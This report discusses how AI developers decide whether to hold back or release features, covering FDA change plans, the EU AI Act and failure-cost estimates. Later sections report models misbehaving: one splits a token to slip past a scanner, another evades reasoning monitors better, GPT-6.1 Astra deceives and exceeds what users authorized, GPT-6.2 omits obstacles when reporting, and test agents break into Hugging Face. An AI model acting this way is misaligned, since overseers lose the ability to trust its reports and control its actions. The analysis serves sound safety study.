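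Registration doesn't help if the developer skips the fifth step. OpenAI changed its software so much after making its forecasts for GPT-5.5 that it could not compare them fairly with the real rates, and it promised to make such comparisons possible in future. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. With that access, they could check a forecast against private data if OpenAI included this in their work.

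### A feature that nobody has used

All these forecasts were for a new model in a product people already used. The researchers caution that their results are not evidence that the method works when a model's capabilities change suddenly.

The recorded messages come from people who knew what the old product could do. If the designer's assistant could only draft emails, she never told it to chase unpaid invoices every Friday. The developer can add a sending tool to the replay and see whether the new model sends a reminder when she asked only for a draft. This is a useful test for one mistake, but it can't show which tasks she will give the assistant once it can send email, or how closely she will watch it.

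WildChat gives a rough idea of how much this matters, because its conversations predate most of today's agent features. When Sheahan and Carroll used them to predict misbehaviour, the errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds most connected with agents, such as lying about tools, as for the rest. The conversations predicted ordinary conversational failures fairly well, so their age alone doesn't explain the difference.

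Memory may be the easiest of the four features to simulate. A developer could take a consenting user's past conversations, generate the notes that the new feature would have saved, and replay a later conversation with those notes. The developer would have to keep each person's conversations together, whereas OpenAI's method strips out the identifiers that link them to an account. To test customization, the developer could replay conversations from business customers who already write their own instructions, if their contracts allow it. Autonomy is harder to simulate because the developer doesn't yet know what people will delegate.

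Staff can supply the first conversations, as they did for OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI treats those results as a signal about risks inside the company rather than a direct measure of safety for customers, who use the agent differently. The other source is a small release, but a product with few users has to include a larger share of them, or wait much longer, to collect enough conversations.

The developer also has to keep collecting conversations. Even without a major new feature, the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. New users of an autonomous assistant are likely to change their habits even faster, as they try it on small tasks and later trust it with larger ones. A forecast based on the first week's conversations would then reflect cautious users, just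 as others were starting to let the assistant work unsupervised.

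## How do medical device rules and EU law treat products that change after approval?

Developers of AI assistants mostly decide for themselves how much to test an update, but makers of medical devices often can't. In the United States, they need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell many devices, and may need it again before they change one. FDA therefore had to decide early how to treat software that learns from new patients' data, because after a few months the software may differ from the version FDA reviewed. FDA now lets makers get a list of future changes approved in advance, and the EU's AI Act has a similar exception. Both work best for products with a narrow purpose and a measurable result.

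### Locked algorithms

The FDA traditionally expected a maker to freeze and validate its design before submitting it for review, as the law firm Hogan Lovells (2019) explained. The agency still reviews devices on the expectation that they will stay largely unchanged in use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

Software fits this system if its algorithm is "locked". In a 2019 discussion paper, FDA defined a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result for the same input every time and does not change with use. The maker can still release new versions, but may need a new review if a change affects safety or effectiveness. An adaptive algorithm keeps learning without anyone modifying it. Arnall Golden Gregory's *FDA's Steps Toward a New Review Framework for Medical Devices* notes that its output may come to differ from what FDA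 cleared.

Locking therefore restricts an algorithm to keep it testable. An adaptive algorithm might improve with every patient, but its test results would apply to a version no longer in use. A locked algorithm can't improve until the next version, and it can become less accurate without changing, for example if a hospital buys a scanner whose images differ from those in the tests.

An AI assistant usually meets only half of FDA's definition. The model's parameters stay fixed between releases, so it does not learn from the freelance designer's emails, but its answers can vary for the same input.

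### Approving changes in advance

In the 2019 paper, FDA also proposed the predetermined change control plan, and in 2022 Congress gave it a legal basis. The maker submits the plan with the device. If FDA authorizes both, the maker can later make the changes described in the plan without a new submission. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced an edition from December 2024.

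A plan has three parts. First, the maker describes the changes it intends to make. It then sets out how it will develop, test and release each one, including the results an update must achieve. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will reduce the risks.

The earlier edition of FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. FDA will consider plans in which the software updates itself, and suggests that makers limit how far those updates can go. It also asks whether the maker has criteria for rolling back an update. Departing from an authorized plan can be illegal, and FDA may seize the device.

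### A permitted change and one that needs review

The 2024 edition gives the example of intensive care software that analyses signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. An update passes only if it reduces false alarms significantly and its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies that set off the alarm) stays within an agreed margin of the original device's.

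FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is three percentage points. The maker needs good evidence that the new sensitivity is above 87%. It tests the retrained model on 1,000 recorded emergencies, and the alarm sounds in 895 of them. Treating the original 90% as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the new sensitivity is

0.895 ± 1.96 × √(0.895 × 0.105 / 1,000) = 0.895 ± 0.019

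The lower end is 87.6%, so the update passes this test. If the maker had only 200 recordings and the alarm sounded in 179, the sensitivity would still be 89.5%, but the lower end would be about 85% and the update would fail.

If false alarms have also fallen significantly, the maker doesn't need a new submission. It updates the labelling, informs users, records the change and releases the new version.

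In FDA's second scenario, the retrained model has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate as before, but it can now also predict instability before it begins. The maker wants to add this to the device's stated uses. That requires a new submission, because the plan did not include the claim or any method for testing such predictions, and FDA has not reviewed the evidence for them.

In this example, the maker compares each update with the original device. If it compared each update with the previous version instead, five updates could each lower sensitivity by three percentage points and still pass, reducing it from 90% to 75%.

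FDA's other hypothetical examples show where it draws the line.

| Device | Change | New submission? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin-lesion software | Runs on two more smartphones | No | The cameras meet the plan's specifications, and the software passed the agreed tests |
| Skin-lesion software | New version for patients instead of doctors | Yes | It creates risks that the plan does not address |
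| Ventilator software | Planned retraining, but checked against a different reference standard | Yes | The maker did not follow the agreed test method |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Also detects a collapsed lung | Yes | The plan does not include this function |

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the maker of Fibresolve, locked software that helps diagnose a lung disease, updated it under an authorized plan. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity (the shares of people with and without the disease, respectively, whom it correctly identifies). The maker also compared the two versions in subgroups of patients to confirm that the new one was not inferior.

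Few makers use these plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, by Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), covers 794 AI devices that FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The researchers call this a possible missed opportunity and say that unidentified barriers remain. One barrier may have been time, since FDA issued its first final guidance for AI devices near the end of 2024. Some makers may also not have planned any significant changes. For 72% of the plans, the researchers found all four elements they looked for: the list of changes, the test methods, the impact assessment and a plan for notifying users.

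### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems used in hiring, credit scoring and education, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements.

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which it was assessed. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in its technical documentation.

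Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and keeps learning from recruiters' decisions. The company documents how often the ranking model will update and what accuracy it must maintain for different groups of applicants. Updates within those limits need no new assessment. Adapting the software to decide which employees to promote would require one, because that changes its purpose.

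*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the description of future changes must be. The paper describes FDA's plans as the most developed model from outside the EU. FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale, whereas under the Act the provider of hiring software normally carries out its own conformity assessment. A vague plan might therefore go unchallenged until an authority asks for the documentation.

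The EU AI Act also requires **post-market monitoring** of high-risk systems. Under Article 72, providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 73, they must report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days. Providers must therefore both test and monitor high-risk systems.

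These duties do not apply yet. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### What reaches a general-purpose assistant

Very little of this applies to the designer's assistant. The FDA regulates software only if it is a medical device, which depends largely on whether its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosis or treatment. The EU's high-risk category also depends mainly on the purpose the provider states in its instructions and marketing. The developer of an assistant offered for everyday writing and office work could add memory, email access and the ability to act alone in a single update, and the rules on substantial modification would not require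 a new assessment.

That changes if someone gives the assistant a high-risk purpose. If the accounting firm that built its own service on the model turned that service into a tool for ranking job applicants, Article 25 would make the firm the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's duties.

The Act's separate rules for the models behind such assistants have applied since August 2025. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, and developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties require testing and some monitoring, but developers do not have to list future product features or set a pass mark for each.

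### Would a change plan work for an assistant?

A developer could write part of such a plan voluntarily. It could commit to releasing a memory feature only if misdirected emails stay below 2 in 10,000 conversations and inappropriate agreement rises by no more than two points. It could measure both, at least roughly, before release and again during a staged rollout.

Deciding what to put on the list is harder. The alarm software's main failures are missing an emergency and sounding when there isn't one, so a maker is unlikely to overlook either. An assistant that helps with invoices, schoolwork and bereavement can fail in far more ways. A plan built on the measures OpenAI already had would not have stopped the GPT-4o update of April 2025, because none covered sycophancy.

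FDA now has a similar problem with medical devices that use generative AI, and published a discussion paper on them in August 2026 (FDA, 2026). Their intended use is harder to confine because they may accept open-ended questions and can change through their prompts, safeguards or underlying model, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). The device maker may not control all of these changes, because many products rely on another company's model, which that company may update after the device is on the market (National Law Review, *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices*).

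One response is to narrow a product's purpose until its maker can test it. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, in 2026 FDA gave two generative tools a designation meant to speed up development and review. The tools draft reports on chest X-rays for a radiologist to check. The designation is not approval for sale. Testers can compare a draft with a radiologist's own report, which they can't do for an assistant that might be asked anything. In June, UpDoc (2026) announced that FDA had cleared what the company called the first medical software with language models that deal directly with patients. In the company's example, the software adjusts a diabetic patient's insulin within limits a doctor has approved. This is the company's own account, but it shows how a language model can have a task with a checkable result.

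Narrowing a product's purpose can also make it less useful, since a general assistant is valuable partly because people can use it for tasks nobody listed. Stating a narrow purpose also doesn't keep users to it, as Microsoft learned when people used its search chatbot for entertainment. FDA is considering how a conversation with a patient can move from giving information to directing action, and whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes any difference. To be effective, a restriction has to be built into the product, for example by making it refuse other requests.

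Rules based on a product's stated purpose may also encourage developers to avoid stating one. A company that offers a chatbot for diabetes has to convince the FDA that the chatbot works. Someone with diabetes can ask a general assistant the same questions, though its developer may never have tested its answers to them. If the approved chatbot improves more slowly or refuses too many questions, patients may choose the less tested assistant.

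In a discussion paper, FDA considers relying less on a complete list of a device's behaviours. It proposes a "competency assessment" modelled on the training of doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical settings (National Law Review, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). A maker might also test the device on past patients' data, or in a hospital without letting its output affect care. FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards, which would move it towards the strategy that AI companies already use. The paper is not policy, and patients, healthcare providers and companies have submitted hundreds of comments on it (Reuter, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, 2026).

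For a general assistant, change plans seem most useful for individual functions. Paying an invoice, for example, has a stated purpose and a right answer, since the correct amount must reach the correct account. A developer could set pass marks for that function, retest it after every change to the model, memory or instructions, and turn it off if it failed. The developer would still need other methods for conversations such as the one where the designer asks whether to forgive the debt.

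## When is it better to hold a feature back, and when to ship and monitor?

A developer that can't set a pass mark for a feature still has to decide whether to release it. Holding it back makes the most sense when a single failure could do lasting damage, or when failures could continue for months without anyone reporting them. Shipping makes the most sense when failures are mild, people notice them quickly and the developer can undo them. For features in between, the developer can roughly estimate how many failures would occur before a fix and compare the damage with the benefit users would lose by waiting.

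### The argument for holding back

Suppose the freelance designer's assistant can draft payment reminders, and its developer is considering letting it send them without approval. The argument against this has three premises. A developer should release a product only if it can put a bound on the harm. Sending reminders without approval removes that bound. Monitoring can't restore it, because it finds failures only after they have affected people. If all three are true, the developer should hold the feature back until it has better tests.

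A critic can reply that nobody has put a bound on the harm an ordinary email program might do, and people are glad to have email. Holding a feature back also has drawbacks that are easy to overlook. OpenAI's head of model behaviour wrote that broad restrictions "always feel safest (and easiest!)" in a post explaining why the company was replacing blanket refusals in sensitive areas with narrower rules, which lennxa reproduced in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. Supporters of restriction can answer that a rough bound is enough except where a failure would be serious. Email users also write the message and choose the address themselves, and they lose that control when a feature acts autonomously.

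The feature leaves some bounds in place. Testers can run the assistant with sending turned on, and a safeguard outside the model can limit the damage however the model behaves. If the assistant also makes payments, a cap of $200 a week limits the designer's weekly loss to that amount. But if one attack works against a million users with the same cap, they could lose $200 million in a week. No such cap exists for the harm from a tactless reminder to an old friend or from months of flattery.

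Monitoring can sometimes stop a model before it does harm, as when OpenAI's monitor pauses its long-running model midway through a session. But the monitor has to detect the problem first, which can be hard. OpenAI found that in one task, a scanner detected an authentication token, a kind of digital key, and blocked the same model. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them while its program was running, so the scanner did not detect the whole token. A monitor can also detect a problem too late, for example by pausing an assistant at the tenth step when it sent a harmful email at the third.

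### OpenAI's argument for shipping

OpenAI has argued for iterative deployment for years. Its case assumes that no fixed set of tests can cover real use, that real use reveals what the tests miss, and that the developer can find and reverse failures before they do much harm. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* describes more than six months of work to make GPT-4 safer before its release, but adds that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab".

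But tests can miss many odd behaviours and still be useful, because they can cover the most dangerous ones and testers can keep adding to them. OpenAI built tests from its long-running model's failures and found that better results on them led to safer behaviour in real use. Both sides can cite this result, because the failures came from real use but OpenAI didn't need a public release to find them.

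In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, a reply to OpenAI, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues that a developer with enough doubt about a model's safety should not respond by releasing it, especially if the release can't be undone. In his view, the developer has to ask whether releasing the model would reduce or increase its uncertainty.

There is good evidence that real use reveals new problems. OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse* reports that after the company opened its models to outside developers in June 2020, misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. It is less clear how long such lessons stay valid. OpenAI once expected advanced AI to arrive in a sudden jump, so that experience with weaker systems would be poor preparation. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, with lessons from each helping it make the next one safe,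 and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

thezvi disagrees about the steadiness. He counts GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 among the releases that plausibly brought sudden changes, and expects future jumps at which existing precautions stop working. OpenAI concedes part of this, calling insights from earlier models useful but not definitive for later ones.

A new feature can also raise the risk abruptly. Once nobody has to approve the assistant's emails, mistakes that the designer used to catch will reach her clients. But the developer can get some warning from the supervised version. If users correct the recipient in 1 of every 10,000 drafts, that is a first estimate of how often an unsupervised assistant would write to the wrong person. The estimate will be too low if people approve drafts without reading them, but getting it this way does far less harm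 than learning the rate from emails that have already gone out.

Lessons from one release are also of little use if the next arrives too soon. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, written soon after GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, noted that GPT-6.1 already existed and claimed that OpenAI could largely train it within a week. Many problems take longer than a week to show up in monitoring, so a developer that wants to learn from each release has to leave enough time before the next, even if it could release sooner.

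The last premise is that developers can reverse failures in time. thezvi defends OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 on this ground. He writes that the fears of misuse look silly in hindsight, but that a gradual release let OpenAI test them while it could still stop the release. He thinks a developer can deploy more aggressively when it has good options if something goes wrong. A developer that has published a model's parameters has few options, because it can't retrieve the copies.

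Despite his objections, thezvi supports iterative deployment for now, with proper precautions. He sees it as mainly a business decision that also happens to be good for safety at present, and says it works only if the developer uses it partly to find out when to stop. OpenAI has sometimes stopped, as it did with its long-running model.

### People who did not agree to a test

A developer that releases a feature to learn how it fails is, in effect, running an experiment on its users. Researchers who experiment on people normally have to explain the risks and ask for consent. Users accept terms of service, but they rarely learn from them which failures the developer suspects or which version they have. The people who got the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025 did not know that some of OpenAI's testers had felt uneasy about it.

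A developer can reply that every new product has unknown faults and that its buyers are not usually considered test subjects. This defence is fair if the developer tested the product properly and had no particular reason for concern, but weaker if it knew of a gap in its tests and left users to fill it.

Asking for volunteers answers much of the objection. The 1,000 people in Anthropic's browser pilot chose to join, and Anthropic had published how often attacks succeeded. But volunteers can consent only for themselves. If the designer joins a trial of unsupervised email, her clients haven't agreed to receive whatever the assistant sends. Consent therefore justifies a trial of memory in private chats more easily than a trial of an agent that writes to other people.

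### Estimating failures before a fix

Whether a developer can correct a fault before it does much harm depends on three quantities:

failures before correction = failure rate × conversations per day × days to correction

Suppose a hypothetical product handles 10 million conversations a day, and a new feature fails in 1 of every 10,000. If everyone gets the feature and the developer takes three days to fix it, there will be about 3,000 failures. If the developer releases it to 1% of users first and takes ten days to fix it, there will be about 100.

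A fault takes longer to correct in a small release because failures accumulate more slowly. Suppose engineers need to see 70 failures to recognise the fault, then three days to trace it and withdraw the feature. In a full release, they see 70 within two hours, but 3,000 more occur while they work. In a 1% release, the first 70 take a week, and only 30 more follow. The small release therefore reduces the failures that occur while engineers respond, but not the number they need to see to notice the fault.

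When most failures go unreported, many can occur before engineers notice a problem. If one victim in 100 complains and the engineers need 70 complaints to notice, there will be 7,000 failures first, whatever the size of the release. That would take a week in a full release and almost two years in a release to 1% of users.

The developer also has to weigh the severity of failures against the feature's benefit. Suppose the feature is worth an average of 5 cents per conversation and fails in one conversation out of 10,000. If each failure is a misdirected reminder that costs someone $20 in time and embarrassment, failures cost an average of 0.2 cents per conversation, and users as a whole are better off with the feature. If each failure is a stolen payment of $5,000, failures cost an average of 50 cents per conversation, which is 45 cents more than the feature is worth.

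Before release, the developer doesn't know whether the fault exists. If it does, starting with 1% of users means 29 million fewer conversations with the faulty feature, which avoids about $13 million of net harm. If it doesn't, the other 99% wait ten days for a feature that works, which costs them about $5 million in lost benefit. Let *q* be the probability that the fault exists. The small release is better than a full one when

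13*q* > 5(1 − *q*)

or when *q* is above about 28%. The table adds a release that starts with 10% of users.

| First release | Days to correction | Failures before correction | Cost of waiting if there is no fault | Better than full release if the chance of a fault exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3 | 3,000 | – | – |
| 10% of users | 3.7 | 370 | $1.7 million | 12% |
| 1% of users | 10 | 100 | $5 million | 28% |

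The smallest first stage is not always best, because starting with 10% prevents most of the failures and the delay costs a third as much. If each failure cost $50,000, the 1% release would be worthwhile even with a 4% chance of a fault.

By the same figures, if the developer withholds a sound feature for six months while it builds better tests, users lose about $90 million in benefit. If it instead releases a faulty feature to 1% of users for ten days, the stolen payments come to about $500,000. On these assumptions, a small release is much better than a long wait. But this comparison weighs small gains for millions of people against heavy losses for a few, so the small release is easier to defend if the developer compensates the victims.

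### Where the estimate fails

The formula works only if the harm ends when the developer corrects the fault. Withdrawing a feature prevents new failures, but it doesn't make a leaked medical record private again, and no compensation makes up for a death. Where failures like these are possible, even the 100 failures in a small release may be too many, and the developer has good reason to withhold the feature. thezvi also considers systems powerful enough to prevent their developer from undoing the release, for example by escaping its control. The number of days to correction then has no limit.

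Some harms go unreported because the people affected don't recognise them. For example, someone whose assistant always agrees with her may be pleased with it. A fault that causes 1,000 failures a day will cause about 180,000 if it goes unnoticed for six months. A developer that can't say who would notice a failure, or how, has no basis for assuming it will be corrected within three days.

Failures can also be correlated, meaning that many happen together for the same reason, whereas a rate of 1 in 10,000 suggests scattered accidents. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a popular invoice template that appears in 1% of conversations. If the instruction works every time, it causes 100,000 failures on the first day, even if the feature had never failed before. A small trial would probably give no warning, because an attacker has more to gain by waiting for the full release.

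Safeguards can fail together too. OpenAI combines several, including safety training, tests and monitoring, so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. Three safeguards that each miss 10% of dangerous actions will together miss only 0.1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they all miss the same actions. thezvi expects shared failures to become more common as models improve, because the skills that get a model past one safeguard mostly get it past the others. He thinks the additional layers may give one extra chance to stop a serious failure, instead of four. He accepts that they work better against ordinary misuse and strange errors made without harmful intent.

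Some evidence supports his concern. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to passages thezvi quotes from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Monitors that also see the model's actions may still catch it. But a developer that relies on monitoring to ship a feature has to retest both the feature and its monitors with every new model.

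### Taking a feature away

Shipping a feature and correcting it later also assumes that users will accept the correction. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from the models users could choose in ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a companion. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days.

The rollback in April had been easier because people had used that version for only a few days, whereas by August some had been talking to GPT-4o for more than a year. The protest shows that withdrawing a familiar model can hurt people and that a company may reverse the decision under pressure. Users might react differently to an urgent safety withdrawal, since OpenAI wasn't removing GPT-4o to correct a newly discovered fault.

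The estimate therefore also needs to include the harm of withdrawing the feature, which grows the longer people have had it. If the designer's assistant has two years of notes about her clients, she loses a working record when the developer turns memory off. The developer may also hesitate longer before turning it off, and more failures occur each day it waits.

Dependence is hardest to handle when the harm is also slow. A memory feature or an affectionate persona might take six months to show its effects on lonely users, and by then they may be the people least willing to give it up. A developer worried about this has reason to hold the feature back from general release until it has run a long trial with volunteers. Telling the volunteers when the trial will end and letting them keep a copy of their notes would make the feature easier to withdraw, though it wouldn't stop them from becoming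 attached to it.

Users may resist a restriction imposed after release, as Microsoft found when they asked for longer Bing chats. Developers usually face fewer complaints if they start with a limit and relax it later, because nobody has yet built habits around the missing feature.

### Competitors and products nobody monitors

Restrictions that drive users to other products may only move the failures there. If a tenth of the 10 million daily conversations move to a competitor whose version fails in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, those users will encounter 1,000 failures a day. That is as many as if the first developer had released its own faulty feature to everyone. The failures may also continue for much longer if nobody monitors the competing product.

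The result depends on how many users leave. If only 1% of conversations move, they produce 100 failures a day, and the restriction prevents far more failures than it causes for as long as the fault would have lasted. Developers have a commercial reason to assume that many users would leave. Each company can also use that argument to justify its own release, and if they all do, no company holds anything back.

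Release decisions also affect competitors directly. thezvi argues that a company that always releases models as soon as they are ready encourages others to do the same, and that the main effect of ChatGPT's launch was a surge of interest in AI and spending on it. He expects strong commercial pressure to remove the features that keep a person in control. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing fiercely for business customers. It notes that OpenAI released its new model days before Anthropic's stock market debut, though the timing alone doesn't show that competition hurried the release.

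Rules that apply to every developer would reduce this pressure, but they would not reach people who run models with public parameters on their own computers. These people can add whatever memory and tools they like and remove the safeguards, and no company sees their conversations or can roll the model back. This weakens the case for withholding a feature that users can easily build themselves. It matters less for a feature that depends on the developer's most capable model, because people can't get the same thing elsewhere.

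### When the fault is in the model

Both strategies assume that the developer can separate the feature from the product, but in September 2026 OpenAI faced a problem in a model itself. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and that the model was supposed to be much better at working without human help. OpenAI dropped the release because the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorized or report clearly on the work it had done.

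The Wall Street Journal reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always disclose its actions accurately in tests. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, which relays the report through Reuters, also quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model had improved in some ways, such as being less inclined to avoid tasks, but not enough in deception or accurate disclosure.

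Restricting features would have solved only part of the problem. A model without access to other apps can't open one without permission, but it can still report that it checked all of a designer's invoices when it skipped two. False reports also make an approval step less useful, because the designer relies on the assistant's account when deciding whether to approve. OpenAI therefore had good reason to withhold the whole model. Its tests found the fault before any customer had the product, which is evidence that testing before release can still stop a bad model.

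OpenAI shipped GPT-6 Astra but at first limited its most advanced cybersecurity capabilities to a group of testers, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. OpenAI could restrict a risky skill to some users, but restricting honest reporting in the same way wouldn't have been useful because every user needs it.

These models also show that a newer version isn't always safer. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT 6 Astra* describes GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. A developer that had assumed this trend would continue might have tested GPT-6.1 less before releasing it.

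On 17 November 2026, nearly two months after dropping GPT-6.1, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the system card, as quoted by thezvi, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, a problem closely related to one of the two reasons for dropping GPT-6.1. The comparison is with GPT-6, so it doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 is better than GPT-6.1, or how much misreporting OpenAI will accept. thezvi considers even the similar scores a bad sign, since he expects more capable models to be riskier and tests to become more misleading.

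Withholding a model protects customers, but the company may still run it internally. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attack, so the agents may have been more dangerous in the test than in the product. After further incidents, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Bloomberg reports that it resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access.
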